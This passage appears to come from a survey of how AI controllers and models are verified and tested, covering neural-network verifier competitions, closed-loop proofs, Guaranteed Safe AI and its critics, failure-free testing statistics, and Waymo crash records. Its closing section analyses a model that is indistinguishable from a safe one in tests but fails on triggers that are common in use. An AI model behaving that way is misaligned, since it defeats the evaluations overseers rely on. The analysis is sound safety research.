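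NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers got the right answer on all 100 such puzzles in a test where the answers were known and each puzzle had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the encounter, and five outputs, one for each turn advisory. A typical property says that for every input in some range, the network must not issue a particular advisory. There are 186 combinations of network and property. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools decided all 186 with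 a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

α,β-CROWN won the competition's main track, deciding 3,164 of 3,373 cases. It combines branch and bound with linear bounds whose slopes it tunes automatically. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers. The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools.

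The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN decided all 18 cases for an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 123 of 200 for two small vision transformers with around 70,000 weights each. The number of undecided neurons, which could be active or inactive depending on the input within the region, matters more. One benchmark consists of existing networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided neurons, and several tools fail on the rewritten versions.

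Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases. It is hard to tell whether this result is a breakthrough or a bug, because the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly every case with a known counterexample. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer running it rounds numbers, so the proof does not quite match the running network.

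### Closing the loop

These results all concern a single pass through a network. To cover a closed loop, a verifier repeatedly bounds the network's output over the current set of states and then propagates that set through the dynamics to get the next set.

The lane-keeping car shows how errors build up. Let the steering come from two neurons:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t) + 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_t).$$

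This equals $-0.2x_t$, so the car behaves exactly as before. If its offset is at most $r$ metres now, it is at most $0.8r + 0.1$ metres after one step. A verifier that passes only intervals between the network and the car cannot derive this bound. The intervals limit the offset to within $r$ and the steering to within $0.2r$, but they don't record that the steering always opposes the offset. The verifier therefore has to allow for a car at the right-hand edge that steers further right.

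| Method | Bound after one step | Starting at 1 metre, after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | $1.2r + 0.1$ | 8.8 metres |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha = 0$ | $r + 0.1$ | 2.0 metres |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha = 1$ | $0.8r + 0.1$ (exact) | 0.55 metres |

When the analysis uses only intervals, even a car that starts exactly at the centre appears able to leave the lane after seven steps. The controller is the same in all three rows.

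Real tools face the same problem with more variables. The ARCH-COMP report on neural network controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 systems. They include CORA and JuliaReach, which appeared in the last section, and CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | JuliaReach 0.5, CROWN-Reach 2.9, CORA 3.2 |
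| Quadrotor (four-rotor drone) | 12 | 192 | CORA 33, CROWN-Reach 3,466, JuliaReach undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | CROWN-Reach 135, CORA 412, JuliaReach undecided |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 128 | CORA 2.3, JuliaReach 7.6, CROWN-Reach 22 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | CORA and JuliaReach undecided |

The quadrotor is the most impressive of these. Its network has three layers of 64 neurons and updates the controls every tenth of a second. The proof shows that the drone reaches its target height within five seconds and stays there. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the claim only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the volume.

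The two robot controllers have the same size and shape, but CORA's proof was about 180 times faster for the one trained on whole sets of states than for the one trained on individual states. The choice of training method can therefore make a controller much easier to prove safe. The docking spacecraft has simple linear dynamics and looks stable in simulation, but CORA's reachable set still grows too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the spacecraft's safety rule, a speed limit that rises with distance from the station and is nonlinear in position and velocity.

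The proofs also depend on easily overlooked details of the model. Three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, and they proved that the controller brings a pendulum into its target range and keeps it there. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as responding continuously, and it found a violation.

Another of the 12 systems, VerticalCAS, is a closed-loop model of aircraft collision avoidance. Nine networks, each with 100 hidden neurons, advise a pilot every second. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another aircraft, is descending, and must stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. If the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proves safety for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, each in about 0.2 seconds or less, and finds violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the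 acceleration that brings the aircraft closest, only the slowest descent passes.

No controller could have passed the two fastest descents, because from the lowest starting height even the strongest climb in the model brings the aircraft within 100 feet after two seconds. Neither rule for the pilot covers every sequence of choices a real pilot could make, which the original specification requires.

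### Learned Lyapunov functions

Unlike most reachable-set proofs, a proof based on a Lyapunov function has no time limit, but it requires finding a suitable function. Researchers now often train a neural network to produce a candidate, then use a verifier to look for states where it fails.

Suppose a car overcorrects, so that each step flips its offset to the other side of the lane and shrinks it by a fifth: $x_{t+1} = -0.8x_t$. Suppose also that the network's candidate is $V(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When the car moves from $x = 1$ to $x = -0.8$, $V$ rises from 1 to 1.6, so the verifier returns $x = 1$ as a counterexample. Training on that point might lower the weight from 2 to 1.1. $V$ then falls from 1 to 0.88 after a step from $x = 1$, and from 1.1 to 0.8 after a step from $x = -1$. Since $V$ and the car's next offset both scale with the size of the current offset,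 these two checks prove that $V$ falls from every state except the target.

The certificate is sound if the final check is sound, even if the network that produced the function was poorly trained. As with barrier certificates, a failed search does not show that anything is wrong with the controller.

One VNN-COMP benchmark pairs a controller with a learned Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, two tools decided all 80 cases and found that 68 held. To keep the problem manageable, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs apply to that network, and extending them to the drone requires a bound on the imitation error. Another benchmark contains 12 learned safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools decided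 all 12 and found six valid and six invalid.

### Controllers that see through a camera

The emergency braking system takes a camera image as input. Equations can describe how a car slows, but no formula gives the pixels a camera records when a child in a dark coat steps out at dusk. The set of images the proof ought to cover therefore has no mathematical description, and verifiers have to use a substitute.

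The most common one is a small change to a known photograph. The vision transformer cases test whether the answer stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range. That covers faint noise, but a shadow or a slight turn of the head changes some pixels far more. Another benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room and lets the camera move. The tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are on the order of ten micrometres or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

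Others train a *generative model*, a network that produces images from a few numbers. In one benchmark, the generator produces an image from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers representing the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. This reduces the problem from thousands of pixels to five inputs. The best tools proved 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. But a proof establishes only that the two networks agree, and it does not cover cyclists or wet windscreens if the generator never produces them.

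A similar benchmark joins a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its inputs are two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. Most tools proved 59 of its 60 cases. The difference between generated and real images plays the same role as the error $\delta_t$ did for the lane-keeping car, but no physical law limits it. Engineers can compare the generator with recorded images, which shows how well it does on those images.

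### Proofs for general AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of proof well beyond vehicles. Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. The AI itself can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs before anyone acts on them.

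AI can help most with the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to write formal proofs that a few hundred lines of trusted code can check, so nobody would need to trust or understand the AI that found the proof. Most network verifiers don't yet output checkable proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring them to do so as a longer-term goal.

Specifications are harder because a rule such as "never give harmful advice" has no formal definition, and a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose starting with narrow targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

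Most of the criticism has been about the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, not physical things. For example, engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions.

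Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats people worry about most. Predicting whether a new virus harms people, Dickson argues, would require simulating years of its activity inside a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state, and a buyer would still have to establish that the machine they received is the one described in the proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology, comparing what the proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

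Some of these objections don't apply to the proposal. A comment published with Dickson's essay points out that a synthesiser doesn't need a simulated human body to refuse a list of known pathogens. Dickson also takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they give three answers. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The second is that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. The third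 is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit.

The third answer is right, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. The second shows at most that a good model could exist inside an AI, not that people could extract and check it. The first is the most useful because it quantifies the problem. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee for a million steps is only 37%. To reach 99.9%, $\varepsilon$ has to be about one in a billion. The proof can't establish that figure, so it has to come from observing how often the model is wrong or from another assumption.

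Human behaviour is the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier can then check the system against all of them, just as the lane-keeping proof allowed for every gust up to a limit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's authors, applies the approach to AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A critic commenting on the reply asks how anyone could construct a set that is sure to contain everything people might do. If the set is broad enough to be safe, it includes people who do something terrible after reading a harmless answer, so almost no chatbot passes. If it is narrower, the proof depends on a claim about psychology that might be false. A bound on human behaviour is therefore much harder to justify than a bound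 on gusts.

Software is more promising, since a program's behaviour is already defined by symbols. Another commenter, though sceptical of most of the programme, thinks its plans for software security are worth saving. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

As of late 2026, AI has made verifiers easier to build, as Vibecheck shows, but verified world models are still mostly a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a formally checkable abstraction of it, but presents this as a vision with early results. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in perception, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.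 In ARCH-COMP, human engineers supply all the equations, the controllers have at most a thousand neurons, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

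## What failure-free testing shows

Testers can count failures without equations for the pedestrian, the road or the network. Suppose they test one emergency stop in each of $n$ situations drawn at random from those the car will meet in use, and every stop succeeds. If each stop fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that all $n$ succeed is $(1-p)^n$.

A large $p$ would make a clean record very unlikely, so the testers can rule out every $p$ for which that chance is below $\beta$. The largest value left solves $(1-p)^n = \beta$. With confidence $1-\beta$, then,

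$$p \;\le\; 1-\beta^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\beta) = \ln 20$ is about 3, so the bound is about $3/n$. Three hundred stops without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the car fails in at most 1% of stops. This conclusion is wrong only if the true $p$ is above the bound and all the stops still succeed, which happens in at most 5% of test campaigns.

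The number of failure-free tests needed depends much more on the target failure rate than on the confidence level. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many tests, but a target failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. That inference holds with 63% confidence, and reaching 95% would take 3 million safe miles.

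A car whose failure probability just meets the target $p$ has about a 5% chance of getting through $3/p$ tests without a failure. That chance rises to 22% if its failure probability is half the target, and to 74% if it is a tenth. So a manufacturer who wants a good chance of passing needs a car that is much safer than the level it will be certified for.

The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and representative and the testers notice every failure. A thousand replays of the same stop on the same dry road amount to one test, and a sample without any children in it gives no evidence about children. The calculation uses no information about the network, so the bound is the same for a controller with two neurons as for one with two billion. "What no test of a black box can establish" covers whether a better test could need fewer runs, and "Adding prior evidence to test results"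 covers Bayesian readings of the same data.

### When a test fails

Hours and miles don't come as separate tests, but the calculation hardly changes. If failures occur independently at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the number of failures in $T$ miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda T$. After $k$ failures, the upper bound on the rate is $\mu_k/T$, where $\mu_k$ solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{-\mu_k}\,\frac{\mu_k^{\,i}}{i!} = \beta.$$

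The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer when the average is $\mu_k$. At 95% confidence, $\mu_k$ is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. One failure doesn't rule out a certificate, but the testers need 58% more miles to reach the same bound.

They have to choose the mileage in advance, though. Suppose a company plans to stop at $3.00/\lambda$ miles if there have been no failures, and to continue to $4.74/\lambda$ if there has been one. Either test alone would have a 5% probability of certifying a car whose true failure rate is exactly $\lambda$. The combined plan raises this to 7.6% because the car has two chances to pass, and more chances would raise it further.

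The company also cannot fix the fault behind a failure and then delete that failure from the count. The repaired car is a different system, so its record starts at zero miles unless there is some argument that the repair did no harm.

### A billion hours

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system meets this limit takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on a thousand units running day and night.

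In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli took a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. They calculated how long testers would wait on average for a single failure. With one copy of the system, the wait is 1.14 million years. Ten copies reduce it to about 114,000 years, a hundred to about 11,400, and ten thousand to 114. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies, and that one failure is too few for a good estimate.

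They did find an exception. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second, so in ten hours it has at least 360,000 opportunities to fail, and each must be extraordinarily safe. A program that handles one input a day has far fewer opportunities, and testers can feed it inputs much faster than real life does. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at the target rate is:

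| Inputs in real use | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Few systems fit the bottom rows, where testing looks feasible. Engineers can't slow down a flight controller to make it easier to test. Slower systems also tend to do more computation per input, so a tenth of a second is optimistic. A person or program must also check each answer. Running 400 million tests may be practical when answers are easy to check, but checking medical advice may take much longer than running the system that gives it.

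### Finding bugs and extrapolating

Testing normally finds faults, and engineers fix them. With a *reliability growth model*, they fit a curve to the failure rates they observe as they remove faults, then use it to predict the failure rate of the final version, which nobody has yet tested for long.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. For program A1, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure probability. The last column below follows from their line.

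| Bugs removed | Measured failure probability per input | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

On this line, each fix divides the failure probability by about four. At ten inputs per second, the target of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission allows a failure probability of $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, which the line reaches after 23 fixes. But testers must find bug 23 before they can fix it, and it causes a failure only about once in $10^{14}$ inputs. The expected wait for that bug alone is 340,000 years. The growth model therefore shortens the 1.14 million years needed for plain testing by a factor of only about three. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

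Even that assumes the line continues for another 17 bugs, which the data do little to support. The last three fixes together reduced program A1's failure probability by a factor of 3.4, less than the line predicts for one fix. After six fixes, the program was failing three times as often as predicted. Certifying the program from the line would mean extrapolating across eleven orders of magnitude.

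Testing also takes too long for slow systems. If a system receives one input per minute in real use and tests run a thousand times faster, the last bug in program A1 would still take 42 years to appear. The last bugs in the other programs would take 19 to 66 years.

Another popular idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Each version's failure rate is practical to test. Independence is harder to establish, because programmers on different teams can make the same mistake in the same awkward case, and even a tiny overlap would make the joint failure rate far higher than calculated. Testers would need about 30 billion hours of testing to confirm the joint rate directly. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments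 can't justify the independence assumption at these failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

### How many miles

Road deaths are more frequent than $10^{-9}$ per hour, so the test mileage required is more manageable. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety against the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

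The vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A real fleet will eventually have deaths, and then people will want to know its actual death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating this rate to within 20% requires $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. A safer fleet would need even longer because its deaths would be less frequent.

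They also ask how many miles a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers, which depends on how much safer it is. For a fleet that is truly 20% safer, their criterion requires about 5 billion miles, which gives the fleet only about an even chance of passing. An 80% chance requires about 11 billion miles.

Showing that a fleet matches human drivers takes fewer miles for injuries than for deaths. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about 4 million miles without a single injury. Even so, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries. When they wrote, Google's whole fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

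### What Waymo's miles show

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, up from 170.7 million six months earlier. Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before releasing its cars, but Waymo built up most of this record while already carrying the public.

With no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the national death rate for 2025.

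But public reports identify two fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles by June 2026. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists one in San Francisco in January 2025. The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in them.

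Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, which is below the national rate, but the 95% upper bound is 6.30 divided by 271.3 million, or 2.32 per 100 million, about twice the national rate. If the public reports missed one fatal crash, the bound is 2.86. If we left out the Tempe crash because the Waymo doesn't seem to have been at fault, the bound would be 1.75, but then we should also leave out crashes in which the human driver wasn't at fault.

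The national rate isn't a very good comparison because it counts deaths, not vehicles in crashes as Waymo's record does, and includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparisons. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), offers a closer one. It counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in the urban areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024. That is 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven.

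| Outcome | Expected at human rate | Waymo | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 20% |
| Any airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 22% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 13% |
| Death | about 6 | 2 known | 105% |

The first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and all four treat the human rate as exact. The record on serious injuries is very strong. Drivers with the human rate would average about 58 serious crashes over this distance, and the chance of three or fewer is less than one in a billion billion. But a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time.

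A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes probably has fewer fatal ones too, but this inference assumes that the two kinds of crash have similar causes. It could fail if a fault caused only rare, very violent crashes. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the simulated cars. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't cover crashes that only a computer would cause.

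With the human rate at 2.2, another 14 million miles without a fatal crash would have brought the bound just below that rate. Waymo drives that far in under a month at its 2026 pace. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. If that counts as a third fatal crash, the mileage needed to bring the bound below the human rate rises from 286 million to 352 million. A company that checked its bound every month and announced the first passing result would give itself extra chances to pass.

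These figures are also averages over miles driven with several years of software and in cities as different as Phoenix and San Francisco. The section "When operation differs from the tests" covers what happens when the software or the city changes.

### Are the human benchmarks fair?

Until mid-2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes of a driverless car to the government, while human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. To make the two sets of reports more comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

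In 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer (95% interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate. Although this is good evidence about crashes, the study provides almost no evidence about deaths. No one died in those crashes, but 50 million miles without a death gives an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

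IIHS is independent of Waymo, but the companies write the crash accounts themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read the same kind of accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these. Jang attributes the misses to how the companies frame their accounts. Human readers may be less swayed by the framing, but Teoh and colleagues call their own coding subjective.

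Two reasonable benchmarks for the same city can also differ by a factor of about five. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues get 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes, but this explains only a factor of 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. If Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries were five times too high, the expected number of serious crashes would fall from 58 to about 12, and the upper bound would rise to two thirds of the human rate. The claim about serious injuries would still hold, but in a much weaker form.

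Road speeds could have a larger effect on deaths. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has the mileage figures to tell whether Waymo drives more on slow streets, where crashes kill fewer people.

The comparison also depends on which humans are included. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and many old cars. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average doesn't make a driverless car "safe". Waymo points to an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That comparison excludes old cars but not drunk drivers.

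Driverless cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Jang finds that 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of human crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Empty cars can't explain the airbag figures, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside.

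Finally, a car can cause a crash without touching another vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 Waymo crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But in October 2025, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so under the company's rules the crash doesn't count in its comparison with human drivers. Police statistics also leave out vehicles that weren't touched.

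## What no test of a black box can establish

If a car hits one pedestrian, that disproves the claim that it never will, but no number of miles without hitting one can prove the claim. The reverse is true of claims that a car can do something. Stopping once within 30 metres from 45 mph proves that the car can do so, but a hundred longer stops would not prove that it can't.

*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) works out which requirements tests can settle. It describes a system by the set of everything the system can do. A system that meets a *prohibition*, such as "never hits a pedestrian", would still meet it if it could do less. A system that meets an *obligation*, such as "can stop within 30 metres", would still meet it if it could do more. A test can show that a system can do something, but not that it can't also do something else. Tests can therefore refute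 only prohibitions and verify only obligations, apart from trivial requirements that every system meets or none does. "Never fails" and most security requirements are prohibitions, so tests can't verify them.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. His reason was that programs have far too many inputs to try. Torabi Dashti and Basin's result doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Even infinitely many tests would not verify a prohibition, because the system might respond differently the next time it gets the same input. For example, a chatbot that picks its words partly at random can refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and comply the next time.

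Verification becomes possible with an extra assumption, such as determinism. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so one test per input is enough, and testers can try every input if there are few of them. But determinism is itself a prohibition, because it forbids two different outputs for the same input, so tests can't verify it. A weaker assumption is that some fixed number of repeats will reveal everything the system can do with an input, but more repeats can't confirm that either. Evidence for either assumption has to come from outside the tests, for instance from the source code. Even the code may not settle the matter if several processes run at once and their order varies. Torabi Dashti and Basin point out that everyday software testing relies on determinism, usually without anyone stating it.

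### Two cars with the same test results

Torabi Dashti and Basin leave out probabilistic guarantees, which are easier to obtain. Even if testers can't prove that a car never fails, they can show with about $3/p$ failure-free tests that it probably fails less often than $p$. A better procedure might need fewer tests.

Suppose car A never fails, and car B behaves exactly like car A except in a set $S$ of situations, where it always fails. $S$ might contain every case in which somebody in a dark coat steps out from behind a white van at dusk. $S$ has probability $p$ under the test distribution.

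The testers draw $n$ situations at random. With probability $(1-p)^n$, none of them falls in $S$, and the two cars then produce identical results, including braking distances.

Now take any procedure that looks at the results and decides whether to certify the car. If it always passes car A, it must also pass car B whenever no test falls in $S$:

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{car B passes}] \;\ge\; (1-p)^n.$$

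Suppose $p$ is just above the failure probability that the certificate allows. Passing car B is then a mistake, and the procedure may make it with probability at most $\beta$. So $(1-p)^n \le \beta$, which means

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{p}.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $\beta = 5\%$, this comes to 299 tests. With only 100 tests, the procedure would certify car B at least 37% of the time.

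Counting failures needs exactly this many tests, so no procedure that always passes a perfect car can use fewer. A procedure that sometimes rejects a perfect car can use slightly fewer. Suppose it passes car A with probability $q$, and somebody picks $S$ at random without looking at the tests. Averaged over the possible choices of $S$, the probability that it passes car B is at least $q(1-p)^n$. Testers willing to reject half of all perfect cars still need about $2.3/p$ tests, compared with $3/p$.

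Recording more than a pass or a fail, such as near misses and braking margins, doesn't help either, because the two cars match on those too outside $S$. Near misses are informative only if they tend to occur in situations similar to those that cause failures, which is an assumption about the car. "Certificates built from sampled behaviour" discusses assumptions of this kind.

*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about a different property. A training algorithm is *stable* if leaving one example out of its training data rarely changes its predictions by much. To test this, a statistician can split the available data into batches, train on each batch twice, with and without its last example, and count how often the prediction at a new point shifts by more than some tolerance.

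This looks wasteful, since the statistician could also reshuffle the data, simulate more of it, or rerun the algorithm on specially designed batches. Kim and Barber prove that none of this can replace fresh data. If the algorithm may be unstable with probability at most $\delta$, and the test may wrongly pass an unstable one with probability at most $\beta$, then with $k$ batches a perfectly stable algorithm passes with probability at most

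$$\frac{\beta}{(1-\delta)^k}.$$

Simple counting achieves this, using the same inequality as for the cars, $q(1-p)^n \le \beta$, in different letters. With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, a perfectly stable algorithm has at most an 11% chance of passing with one batch and 29% with ten. It needs 22 batches to be sure of passing.

Their proof also builds a near-copy of a stable algorithm, which goes wrong only when its training data contains one particular value that the test will almost certainly never include. Inspecting one part of a system doesn't help much if the uncertainty is in another part. For example, letting the statistician read every trained model in full barely changes the limit, even if all the models are straight lines, because the training algorithm is still a black box.

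The proof requires a very large range of possible data, because a test could try everything on a short list. Computers have only finitely many inputs, but usually far too many to test. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten words. Kim and Barber expect similar limits for tests with a realistic computing budget, but have not proved them.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

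Car B fails as often in use as in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that fails much more often in use. The model is indistinguishable from a safe one except on a set of *trigger* inputs. An input is a trigger with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in use. Loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and $L$ is the gap between the model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs.

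An evaluator runs $m$ random tests and estimates the average loss in use. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the average error of this estimate is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Take $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $m = 10^5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, and suppose that the safe model causes no harm. The true average loss is 0 for the safe model and 0.1 for the other. There is about a 90% chance that the tests include no trigger, in which case the evaluator can't tell the two models apart. The bound is $0.025 \times 0.905$, or about 0.023.

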